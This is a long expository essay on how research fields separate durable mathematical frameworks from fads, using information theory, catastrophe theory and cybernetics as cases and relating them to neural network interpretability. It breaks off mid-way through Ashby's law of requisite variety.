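# How Research Fields Tell Lasting Mathematical Frameworks from Fashionable Ones, and What This Means for Neural Network Interpretability

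## What does it mean for a mathematical framework to pay off?

A mathematical framework is a body of definitions, theorems and methods that researchers offer to describe many different systems. Calculus, probability theory and game theory are examples. Researchers often borrow frameworks from other fields. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations for species that compete for the same food, and since the late 1980s students of innovation have used the same equations for technologies that displace one another. In the 1970s physicists built the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model to explain spin glasses, a family of magnetic alloys with unusual behavior. Researchers have since used the model in computer science, neural network research and the study of financial markets, as Knuuttila and Loettgers recount in *Model templates* (2023).

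A field that borrows a mathematical framework may keep it permanently, or may publish on it heavily for a decade or two and then stop using it. Lasting and short-lived frameworks are hard to tell apart in the early years because both have real theorems and enthusiastic experts. This is now a practical problem for people who study neural networks, the systems behind today's AI. Mathematicians and computer scientists propose using several branches of geometry, topology and statistics to explain what happens inside a network, and each takes years to learn well.

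### Mathematics, tool and outlook

Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of how much data a channel can carry and how reliably, and saw it become a craze. In a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956), he noted that people were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and the theory of organisation, and warned that a few exciting words such as "entropy" would not solve everyone's problems. The editorial distinguishes three things that enthusiasts often confuse.

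Information theory includes a body of mathematics, a tool, and an outlook. Shannon described the hard core of the mathematics as a strictly deductive system. Its theorems follow from their assumptions, and no experiment on people or animals can refute them. Communication engineers use those theorems as a tool for designing actual systems. The outlook is the general claim that the mathematics explains a wide class of phenomena, so that a mind or an economy is at bottom a processor of information. Claims like this need evidence from outside the mathematics. In Shannon's example, if a person in some situation behaves like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact about people, and only experiments in many situations can establish it.

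A framework's theorems, tools and outlook can each succeed while the others fail. A theorem may be true but useless outside mathematics. A tool may work very well on one kind of system while the outlook that made it famous turns out to be wrong. Disputes over frameworks last so long partly because a defender can be right about the theorems while a critic is right about the failed applications.

People confuse the three because, as Knuuttila and Loettgers argue, researchers rarely borrow equations alone. Take the Kuramoto model, which describes many oscillators, each pulled a little towards the rhythm of the others. Whoever borrows it also borrows the idea of synchronisation, and with it a sense of which systems are worth studying and which questions to ask about them. Knuuttila and Loettgers call this package of mathematics and general concepts a model template. Without the concepts, nobody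 would know where to try the equations, but the concepts also restrict how researchers can describe a new system. To use the Lotka–Volterra equations for technologies, a researcher has to treat technologies as populations that grow and interact, although technologies interact only through decisions that people make. A model usually needs some adjustment before it can be applied in another field, and *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) sketches a taxonomy of the changes modellers make.

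The mathematician Jacob Schwartz gave a less friendly account in a 1962 essay, which Glasner (2019) quotes at length in *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind*. Schwartz complained that one can build theorems on any assumption, sound or silly, and that the theorems then make the assumption seem more credible than it should. In his words, "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad." He thought physicists had some protection against this. Solving the Schrödinger equation for the hydrogen atom takes a mathematician real effort, but a physicist knows that the equation leaves out spin, magnetic and relativistic effects, and so does not take its finer technical features too seriously. Someone who borrows a framework for a new field often lacks that sense of what the equations omit, and cannot get it from the mathematics, because the assumptions are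 chosen before the mathematics starts.

### Paying off, and fashion

A framework pays off in a field when it gives the field predictions, explanations or tools that were not available without it. Redescribing known facts is not enough, because almost any flexible framework can do that, and the new description may be elegant and even correct without adding anything.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between accuracy and fruitfulness, two of the qualities that Thomas Kuhn said scientists look for in a theory. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines both as probabilities. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its makers already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they could not yet see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the way engineers train a machine learning system on one set of examples and test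 it on another set that they held back. Paying off is closer to fruitfulness but requires more, because the framework must also predict new data better than a plain curve through the old data does.

Fashion here means a rise and fall in a framework's use that its results in the field of application do not explain. Shannon suspected this of information theory in 1956, writing that it had perhaps grown "to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". But popularity alone proves little either way. Information theory was then a bandwagon in some fields and a working tool in communication engineering. Decline also proves little, because researchers may stop using a framework once it has answered their question or led to something better. A count of papers per year can show the rise and fall, but somebody still has to judge whether the results explain them.

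A short episode from the history of neural networks shows how a theorem can be true while its application is empty. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved a surprising fact about continuous functions of several variables, with each variable confined to a bounded interval. One can build every such function exactly out of addition and continuous functions of a single variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ) ), with q running from 0 to 2n.

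For example, multiplication of positive numbers is a function of two variables, but it can be written as xy = exp(log x + log y), which uses only one-variable functions and a sum. A neural network also computes by adding numbers and passing the sums through one-variable functions. The theorem therefore seems to guarantee that a network of modest, fixed size can compute any continuous function, and some researchers in the late 1980s read it that way.

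Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant to networks. The inner functions φ are extremely jagged, while those in a real network are smooth. The outer functions Φ change with every target function f and are at least as complicated as f itself, so finding them is no easier than the original problem. Kurková (1991) replied in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* that these objections lose their force if a close approximation is enough. Ordinary smooth units can then replace the jagged functions, and the argument gives an upper limit on how many units the network needs. This was a real but modest gain, because other mathematicians had already shown by different routes that networks can approximate any continuous function.

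So the same theorem had an empty application and a useful one, and the difference lay in what people used it for. The historical sections that follow make similar comparisons on a larger scale, between the parts of a framework that lasted and the parts that did not. The theorems within a single framework are much the same, so the different outcomes must mostly have another explanation. Comparing a famous failure with calculus would not isolate that explanation, because the two differ in almost everything, including the quality of their theorems. Even within a framework, the mathematics is only roughly constant, because different users rely on different theorems. Fields such as optics and sociology also differ in more than the equations they use.

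### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output the probabilities of "dog" and "cat". The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU unit, that function is max(0, z), where z is the total, so a positive total stays the same and a negative one becomes zero.

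ReLU units are about as simple as nonlinear functions can be, but they combine into more complex shapes. For example, two of them add up to the absolute value of x, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whose graph has two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Adding more units and layers gives the graph more pieces, but each piece is still linear. Language models also contain other components, such as attention layers, which move information from one word to another.

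Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples, and start from random weights. A training program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss).

It repeats this many times. One can picture the loss as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, and training as a walk downhill.

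Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate number in a network, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. They think the obstacle is complexity, because the rules are simple and visible but what they produce across billions of weights is very hard to describe.

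Interpretability researchers usually start from activations, which are the outputs of the units in one layer of a network. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers for each input, and these can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation point is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

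A direction doesn't have to line up with any single unit. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features along perpendicular directions, each turned 45 degrees from the units' axes. Each unit will then respond to both features and be hard to interpret by itself, even though the layer keeps the features separate and a rotation would align each one with a single unit.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions, which causes some interference when it reads them back. It has long been the leading explanation for units that respond to several unrelated things, though Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the early image network that helped convince researchers of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train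 to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction is one feature. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders as a practical tool that came from a theoretical idea, although their record is mixed.

### Why interpretability researchers want mathematics

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Its most demanding branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the causes of that behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a method in which researchers propose some internal variables, derive predictions from them, then intervene on the network to test those predictions. Part of the motive is safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities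 update*, reports that Anthropic's newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it is doing.

Plausible explanations are too easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to human emotions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests it ran. The paper points to similar results in interpretability, where several popular methods produce reasonable-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that each looked valid but contradicted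 each other. The field had no agreed way to choose between them.

Mathematics might help by making assumptions explicit and by working out what a test can show. A small calculation from Shi and colleagues shows the limits of a common test for a feature, which is to try to predict it from the activations with a linear formula. Suppose two features are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of each other, and a single number h stores the first minus the second. The best linear formula explains exactly half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A pair of ReLU units can instead estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), which is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. These estimates explain 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variation, or about 99% when p is one in a hundred. So a poor score on the linear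 test does not show that a feature is absent. This is hard to see from experiments alone but can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

It is uncertain whether mathematics can go much further. Simon and colleagues, who are optimists about theory, concede that interpretability is still a largely qualitative science. They think this is natural because meaningful properties are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. They expect theory to explain when the field's working assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions, or that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs.

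One way to judge whether an interpretability framework pays off is to ask which claims about features it supports. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about a feature. The next three are that one can read the feature's value accurately, that one has found its true direction, and that a reconstruction of the activations can replace the originals without changing what the network does. The top two are that altering the feature changes behaviour by the route the explanation describes, and that the explanation predicts the results of interventions nobody used in building it. Meeting a lower level does not establish a higher one, because a researcher can read a feature from the activations with near-perfect accuracy even when the network does not use it.

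## Why did catastrophe theory collapse in some fields and last in others?

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in conditions can make a system jump from one state to another. René Thom developed it in the 1960s, and Christopher Zeeman applied it to psychology, economics and politics. Most social scientists had dropped it by the end of the 1980s, but physicists still use it to study light, even though both groups relied on the same theorem.

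### How a gradual change causes a jump

Catastrophe theory deals with systems that settle at a low point, like a ball in a valley. The ball's position x is the state of the system, and the height of the landscape at x is a smooth function V(x), called the potential. Outside conditions, called control parameters, change the shape of the landscape. Usually the ball follows the bottom of its valley as the valley shifts. But sometimes the valley gets shallower until it vanishes, and the ball rolls into another valley that may be far away. Thom called this jump a catastrophe, whether or not it does harm.

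The best-known example, the cusp catastrophe, has two control parameters, a and b:

V(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

The ball can rest only where the slope is zero, which means x³ + ax + b = 0. This equation usually has either one solution, at the bottom of a single valley, or three, at the bottoms of two valleys and the top of the hill between them. On the border between these cases, a valley merges with the hilltop, and the curvature there is also zero, so 3x² + a = 0. Eliminating x from the two equations gives 4a³ + 27b² = 0, as Robbin (2013) shows in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*. On a plot of a against b, this is a curve whose two branches meet at a sharp point, or cusp.

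Suppose a = −3 and b = 0. The landscape has two equally deep valleys, at x = 1.73 and x = −1.73, and the ball is in the right-hand one. Raising b tilts the landscape to the left. At b = 1 the ball has moved only to x = 1.53, although the left-hand valley is now much deeper. At b = 2 the right-hand valley disappears, and the ball falls from x = 1 to x = −2. If b is then lowered, the ball stays in the left-hand valley until that valley disappears at b = −2, and then jumps from x = −1 to x = 2. So for any b between −2 and 2, the ball's position depends on where it was before, which is called hysteresis. If a = 3 instead, there is only one valley whatever b is, and the ball never jumps.

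The calculation assumes that the ball stays in its valley until the valley disappears, but some systems follow a different rule. Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) gives the example of water, which normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, as if the ball moved to the deeper valley as soon as there was one. Under that rule, both jumps in the example above would come at b = 0, with no hysteresis. But water heated carefully enough can go well past its boiling point before it turns to vapour. So the shape of the landscape alone doesn't determine when the jump will come.

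### Thom's theorem

Thom found that sudden changes typically take only seven forms in systems that minimise a smooth potential and have at most four control parameters.

A rough count shows why. Near an ordinary minimum the potential looks like x², and a small change in the controls only moves the minimum a little. For the minimum to disappear, the x² term has to vanish. Adjusting one control can remove it, which leaves x³. A second control can also remove the x³ term and leave x⁴, and so on up to x⁶ with four controls. The potential can also become flat in two directions at once, but then the x², xy and y² terms must all vanish, which takes at least three controls. A system may have thousands of other state variables, but if the potential is still curved in those directions, they play no part in the jump.

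| Catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 + ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 + ax³/3 + bx²/2 + cx |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 + ax⁴/4 + bx³/3 + cx²/2 + dx |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + c(x² + y²) |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

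The list of elementary catastrophes grows to eleven with five controls and becomes infinite with more (Rosser, 2003, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*).

The theorem's conditions matter a great deal in applications. Two potentials have the same form if a smooth change of the controls and state variables turns one into the other, apart from an added term that depends only on the controls. The theorem covers generic potentials, which keep their form under any small disturbance, and a tiny change can make any other potential generic. The theorem describes a potential only near one equilibrium point.

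So a researcher who knows that a system has a potential and two controls can conclude that any sudden change will look up close like a fold or a cusp, after some unknown stretching and bending of the axes. This stretching is smooth, but it can be large enough to turn jumps at b = −2 and b = 2 into jumps at 0.1 and 700.

### Dogs, prisons and stock markets

Thom presented the theory in a 1972 book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, which was largely about how embryos take shape. *Continuous models* contains Thom's own description of the method, in which a scientist assumes that some differential equation governs a process and deduces what follows from its existence, without knowing the equation. Thom was already famous for the work that won a Fields Medal in 1958, and the book sold well though few buyers could understand it, as Szpiro (2006) recounts in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*.

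Zeeman was better at promoting the theory. In his 1976 *Scientific American* article, he suggested that it could give the "inexact" sciences a mathematical language, and that its most important uses might be in biology and social science. He offered models of arguments, self-pity, war, stock market crashes and anorexia. Writing with Isnard, he was more cautious, and the two hoped their "modest examples" would encourage specialists to try the theory. *Newsweek* covered it in January 1976, and *Science News* ran features in 1974 (*Catastrophe Theory*) and 1977 (*Catastrophe Theory: The First Decade*). Linguists and traffic engineers also took it up, and it inspired a painting by Salvador Dalí.

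Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs shows how these applications worked. Its control parameters are rage and fear. Zeeman took from Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, the idea that both show in a dog's face, with an open mouth and bared teeth indicating rage and flattened ears indicating fear. The state variable is the dog's behaviour, which Zeeman arranged on a scale from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. The order is sensible, but the scale has no unit, so nobody can say whether the step from growling to snarling is larger than the step from snarling to attack. The model uses a likelihood for each behaviour instead of a potential, and the dog settles at a peak of likelihood rather than at a minimum of a potential.

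An angry dog attacks and a frightened dog flees. A dog that is both angry and frightened may do either but is unlikely to stay neutral, so the likelihood of its behaviour has two peaks, at attack and flight. Zeeman concluded that a graph of behaviour against rage and fear must be a folded surface with a cusp. This implies that an attacking dog that becomes steadily more afraid will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee, and that a cowering dog that becomes steadily angrier will suddenly attack.

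Little in this model seems to come from Thom's theorem. The two peaks come from observation, and sudden switching follows once there are two likely behaviours and nothing stable between them. The theorem does add that the surface has no fold more complicated than a cusp, but only near the cusp point, and only if rage and fear are the only controls. With a third control, such as the distance to an escape route, the theorem would also allow a swallowtail. The article gives no measurements from real dogs. Zeeman admitted that the model described the behaviour but did not yet explain it, and suggested that the mechanism lay in the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

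The same article describes a toy, Zeeman's "catastrophe machine", that has every part the theory requires. It is a cardboard disk pivoted on a board, with two rubber bands attached near the disk's edge. The other end of one band is fixed to the board, and the user moves the free end of the other. The two coordinates of that free end are the controls, and the angle of the disk is the state. The potential is the energy stored in the stretched bands, and friction brings the disk to rest at a minimum. If the user marks each position of the free end where the disk suddenly swings round, the marks form a diamond with four cusps. The machine's equilibrium surface is folded like the one in the dog model, but here anyone can measure the controls and check the jumps.

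A model of fish that defend nests on coral reefs comes closer to a real test. A fish that flees from a larger intruder turns to fight when it gets near its nest, and a fish that chases an intruder away eventually gives up and goes home. Zeeman predicted that the fish turns to fight at a smaller distance from the nest than the distance at which it gives up the chase. A biologist could measure both distances and find the prediction false. But any switch with a delay would produce the same kind of gap, with no need for Thom's theorem. For example, a thermostat can turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

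### The attack of 1977 and the replies

In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Héctor Sussmann criticised the social models from an openly Popperian position, which holds that a scientific theory must make claims that observation could refute. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Sussmann brought the criticism to a much larger audience with *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory*, published in *Nature*. The same year, Gina Kolata reported on the doubts in *Science* under the headline "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes".

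Sussmann and Zahler's most damaging charge, in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), was that the models explain very little. They examine Isnard and Zeeman's model of war, whose controls are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and call the catastrophes in such models "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". They argue that the models use no deep mathematics, that Thom's theorem gives users no useful information, and that simpler tools work better. The dog model is open to the same complaint. Zeeman had written in 1976 that experiments over the next decade would decide the method's worth. That was fair, but it meant the models were still proposals rather than results.

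When Zeeman did use data, the critics objected to the measurements. A model of the 1972 unrest at Gartree Prison had two control variables, "alienation" and "tension". Zeeman measured alienation by adding punishments and segregations, and tension by adding sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. Nothing shows that a welfare visit indicates the same thing as a day of illness, or indicates it to the same degree. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory, accepts most of the criticism of this study.

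Sussmann and Zahler also argued that one can fit some surface to any set of points, so data from a small region can never confirm the shape of the whole. Rosser replies that this would rule out every nonlinear statistical model. Statisticians did develop proper ways to fit a cusp to data. Fischer and Jammernegg, for example, used US figures from 1957 to 1983 to estimate the cusp point at about 7% unemployment and 7% expected inflation, though Rosser notes that they took the underlying model from an earlier ad hoc proposal.

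It was also unclear whether the theorem applied at all, because it assumes that a system has a potential, a landscape on which the system moves like a ball rolling downhill. Many systems have none. Fox and rabbit populations that rise and fall in a repeating cycle, for instance, cannot have one, because a ball that only rolls downhill never returns to where it started. The economist Yves Balasko concluded that few economic models have a potential. One reply is that a system may need only a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always decreases as the system settles. But nobody can check for one in a model that consists only of a sketch.

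Many modellers also treated time as a control parameter, which the theory does not allow directly. Thom answered that one can place the catastrophe inside a larger system that includes time, provided the two fit together in the right way. Rosser doubts that anyone could verify that fit in practice, and says models with time as an explicit control are not really catastrophe theory.

Critics added that the seven forms describe only a small part of what systems can do, since a system may also settle into a cycle or into chaos. This is true, but it refutes only the claim that the seven forms were enough for everything. Zeeman had already said that they could not describe the whole brain, because it has rhythms such as alpha waves.

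Defenders complained of unfair treatment. Zeeman and several others, including the physicist Michael Berry, wrote a letter to *Nature* titled *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) says that the letters exposed many errors and misquotations in Zahler and Sussmann's article, and that Zahler's reply introduced new ones. Even so, the Gartree study and the missing potentials were real problems.

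In 1983 Thom wrote that the critics' main complaint, that the models were of little practical use, was "in essence well founded", but he defended qualitative understanding. In his 1972 book, he imagined an experiment that produces a curve, and two theories about it. One theory's curve lies closer to the data on average but has the wrong shape, while the other's has the right shape but lies further away. Thom expected a scientist to keep the theory with the right shape. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, goes further and values catastrophe theory as a philosophy of nature that helps people understand reality rather than act on it.

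Thom's example is convincing for a curve whose axes have fixed scales. It gives less support to Zeeman's dog model, which allows any smooth stretching of the axes and so loses most of what people mean by shape. Stretching preserves only the number of stable behaviours and the way they join up, and Zeeman had assumed that number from the start.

### Did economists overreact?

In the decade before 2003, hardly any papers in leading economics journals mentioned catastrophe theory. Rosser argues that economists rejected good models along with bad ones. For example, some regional trade models by Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann met all the theory's mathematical conditions.

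Rosser's main example is Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock market, which has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists buy when a share is worth more than its price, and chartists buy because the price is rising. When fundamentalists dominate, the market is stable. As chartists make up more of the market, it passes the cusp point and a crash becomes possible. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the chartists do not have rational expectations, meaning they do not forecast as well as the available information allows. Most financial economists at the time would have agreed. After US shares fell 22% on October 19, 1987, models with several kinds of trader became respectable. They are now common, and some of the papers that use them cite Zeeman.

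Barunik (2009) tested the cusp model using the ratio of put to call options as a measure of chartists and trading volume as a measure of fundamentalists. The model fitted the 1987 crash better than the alternatives did, but not the fall after September 11, 2001, plausibly because the 2001 shock came from outside the market. Fitting the 1987 crash does not show that the model can predict future crashes.

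Rosser is right that the critics dismissed the stock market model for a bad reason. Later economists kept its idea about traders, but few of their models use Thom's theorem. Rosser also counts the many current models with multiple equilibria as close relatives of catastrophe theory, but notes that economists knew about multiple equilibria in the nineteenth century.

Rosser's strongest evidence comes from ecology, where people kept using fold and cusp models for fisheries and forests. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold model of Great Lakes trout to look for a way to maximize the catch without causing a collapse. In 2003 Florian Wagener studied a polluted lake and found that a type of cusp described in Thom's book guarantees a threshold between two best policies. Wagener's paper never uses the words "catastrophe theory", and Rosser suspects that some authors avoid the name because of its reputation,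 so part of the apparent collapse was a change in what people called the theory.

### Where the mathematics earned its place

In 1982 the US Office of Naval Research paid for a review of whether catastrophe theory could help to run organisations. The resulting review, *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), includes an overview by the mathematician Ian Stewart. He writes that physicists deduce catastrophes from an equation they already trust, while social scientists mostly see a jump and guess that a catastrophe underlies it. He calls the physical applications sound and most of the social ones speculative. The review recommended waiting before doing any further work on organisations, and funding social science projects only if the researchers named their variables and explained how to measure them.

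Light is the clearest case of deduction. A caustic is a bright line where curved glass, water or metal concentrates light, such as the pointed curve on the surface of a cup of coffee in sunlight. Light rays follow paths whose travel time is stationary, which means that changing the path slightly barely changes the time. Travel time therefore serves as the potential. The controls are the coordinates of the point where the light arrives, so there are two on a flat surface and three in space. Three rays reach each point inside the coffee-cup cusp and one reaches each point outside it, just as the cubic equation has three solutions or one. The bright line marks where two of the rays merge. Rays don't have to settle at a minimum, so the question of when a ball jumps doesn't arise.

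In this setting, the theorem implies that a stable caustic in space can contain only folds, cusps, swallowtails, and hyperbolic and elliptic umbilics. A lens that focuses all its light to a perfect point is not generic, and any small flaw in the glass breaks the point up into these forms. Berry used the umbilics to predict new effects in caustics and fluid flow, and confirmed them by experiment.

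The forms also give numbers. In wave optics, the amplitude of light of wavelength λ near a caustic is proportional to

√k ∫ exp(ikV(u)) du, with k = 2π/λ,

where u labels the possible paths and V is the length of the path. At a cusp V behaves like u⁴, so the integral shrinks as k^(−1/4) and the amplitude grows as k^(1/4). Brightness is the square of amplitude, so it grows as k^(1/2). On a fold V behaves like u³, and brightness grows as k^(1/3). Halving the wavelength therefore makes the peak about 41% brighter at a cusp but only 26% brighter on a fold. A smooth change of coordinates cannot alter these exponents. An optical physicist can therefore use the theorem without knowing the exact shape of the glass, while a psychologist has no comparable quantity to measure in the dog.

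Engineers also have a potential they can write down, namely the elastic energy of a structure. A strip of card squeezed between two fingers bows up or down, and if it bows up, pressing on it makes it snap down. Squeezing lowers a, and the pressure is b. Some structures, such as thin shells, are more dangerous because they have no stable buckled state to snap into. Their potential has −x⁴/4 in place of x⁴/4, so there is one valley between two hilltops, and a perfect structure fails only when the load brings a down to zero. With a small imperfection b, it fails earlier, at

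a = 3(b/2)^(2/3).

An imperfection of 0.002 makes the structure fail at a = 0.03, fifteen times the imperfection. Making the imperfection a thousand times smaller reduces this loss only a hundredfold. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter derived this two-thirds rule in 1945, before Thom's theorem. Catastrophe theory explained why many different structures follow the rule, and helped with harder cases in which a structure can buckle in two ways at once.

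Catastrophe theory lasted in mathematics, where its results did not depend on whether a cusp describes the behavior of dogs. Hassler Whitney had described the fold and the cusp in 1955, before Thom, and Vladimir Arnold and others later extended the classification far beyond Thom's seven forms. By 1983 Stewart considered the elementary theory finished, and mathematicians were adapting it to systems with symmetry, boundaries or random noise. The work continues under the names singularity theory and bifurcation theory, and singularities of a different kind appear in a theory of machine learning. Recent work gives practical tests for finding Thom's forms in equations that have no potential, including equations for chemicals that react as they spread.

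### The return to embryos

Zeeman's most successful idea in the social and life sciences came from biology, where Thom had started. An embryo's backbone develops from blocks of tissue called somites, which form one after another from head to tail. In 1976 Jonathan Cooke and Zeeman proposed that cells carry a clock, and that a wave of sudden change moves slowly along the embryo. Each tick of the clock determines which cells the wave turns into the next somite. In 1997 biologists found a gene in chick embryos whose activity rises and falls every 90 minutes, the time a chick embryo takes to form one somite. The clock has become a standard part of developmental biology, though it owes little to Thom's list of seven elementary catastrophes.

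Later researchers returned to Thom's landscapes more directly. In the worm *C. elegans*, six cells in a row can each take one of three fates when the vulva forms, depending on signals from a nearby cell and from one another. Corson and Siggia (2012), in *Geometry, epistasis, and developmental patterning*, modelled each cell as a ball in a landscape that the signals tilt, with one valley for each fate. They set most of the parameters from existing data on mutant worms. The model then predicts how often each fate should occur when researchers cross two mutant strains. It also accounts for experiments that biologists had taken as evidence that the two signalling pathways suppress each other. In the model, the signals add up, and the curved landscape produces the apparent suppression.

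*Geometry of gene regulatory dynamics* (Rand, Raju and colleagues, 2021) addresses the old objection that catastrophe theory assumes a potential. It uses a result by the mathematician Stephen Smale to show that a broad class of gene network models behaves like a ball rolling downhill, given a suitable measure of distance. Biologists can therefore argue for the condition that Zeeman had to assume in his model of dog aggression, at least when cells settle into fixed states instead of cycling. The paper also lists every three-way choice between cell fates that two control parameters can produce.

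In *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics during cell fate transitions*, Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022) fitted such a landscape to mouse stem cells. They exposed the cells to different combinations of signals and counted how many became each type. Their landscape accurately predicts these proportions, and it contains two kinds of decision. In one, a cell's valley has an exit on each side, and the signals determine which exit opens. In the other, the valley has a single exit, and the signals change where it leads. The second kind is not on Thom's list, because the change lies in the long route between valleys, and his theorem describes only what happens close to an equilibrium. The model doesn't identify the genes responsible, which biologists still have to find in the laboratory.

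## Why did cybernetics fade while control theory and information theory lasted?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its popularity peaked in the 1950s, two decades before that of catastrophe theory, and its supporters hoped for even more from it. Engineers still use its two central ideas, feedback and information, every day, but the universal science that some of its founders wanted to build on them never took shape.

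### Purpose as feedback

A system has feedback when its output affects its later input. In a house with a thermostat, the heater warms the room, and the warmth then switches the heater off. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used feedback to explain purpose. In their sense, a torpedo that steers towards its target has a purpose because its remaining error controls what it does next, while a clock has none because its orderly motion is not directed towards any final state. Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Feedback removes that difficulty, since only the present error moves the torpedo's rudder.

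The three deliberately left out the internal structure of the object, so they could apply the same analysis to machines and animals. Their best example concerns feedback that goes wrong. Suppose a controller measures its error and makes a correction of k times that error, so that

next error = (1 − k) × present error.

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, 2 and 1. If k is 2.5, the controller overcorrects, and the error goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in deliberate movement. Neuroscientists still use control theory to study the cerebellum. But many now think the cerebellum predicts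 the results of movements, because signals from the limbs arrive too late to guide fast movements.

Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in *Cybernetics* (1948), a book full of difficult mathematics that had sold over 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. From 1946 to 1953, the Macy Foundation paid for a series of conferences in New York on feedback in "biological and social systems". The mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson attended.

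### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, presented the law of requisite variety, one of cybernetics' best-known theorems, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby pointed out that a good regulator blocks information. If people in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is not working well. The law limits how much information a regulator can block.

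A disturbance sets a dial to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, all equally likely. A regulator sees the dial and tries to make its final position as predictable as possible, either by leaving it alone or by turning it four places. If the regulator leaves positions 0 to 3 alone and turns 4 to 7 back to 0 to 3, four final positions remain. No strategy leaves fewer, because each response sends different disturbances to different positions, so at most two disturbances, one for each response, can lead to the same final position. Eight disturbances therefore produce at least 8/2 = 4 final positions.

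In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety, two responses have 1 bit, and at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits must remain. When the options are not equally likely, one can use Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures average uncertainty in bits:

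H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses).

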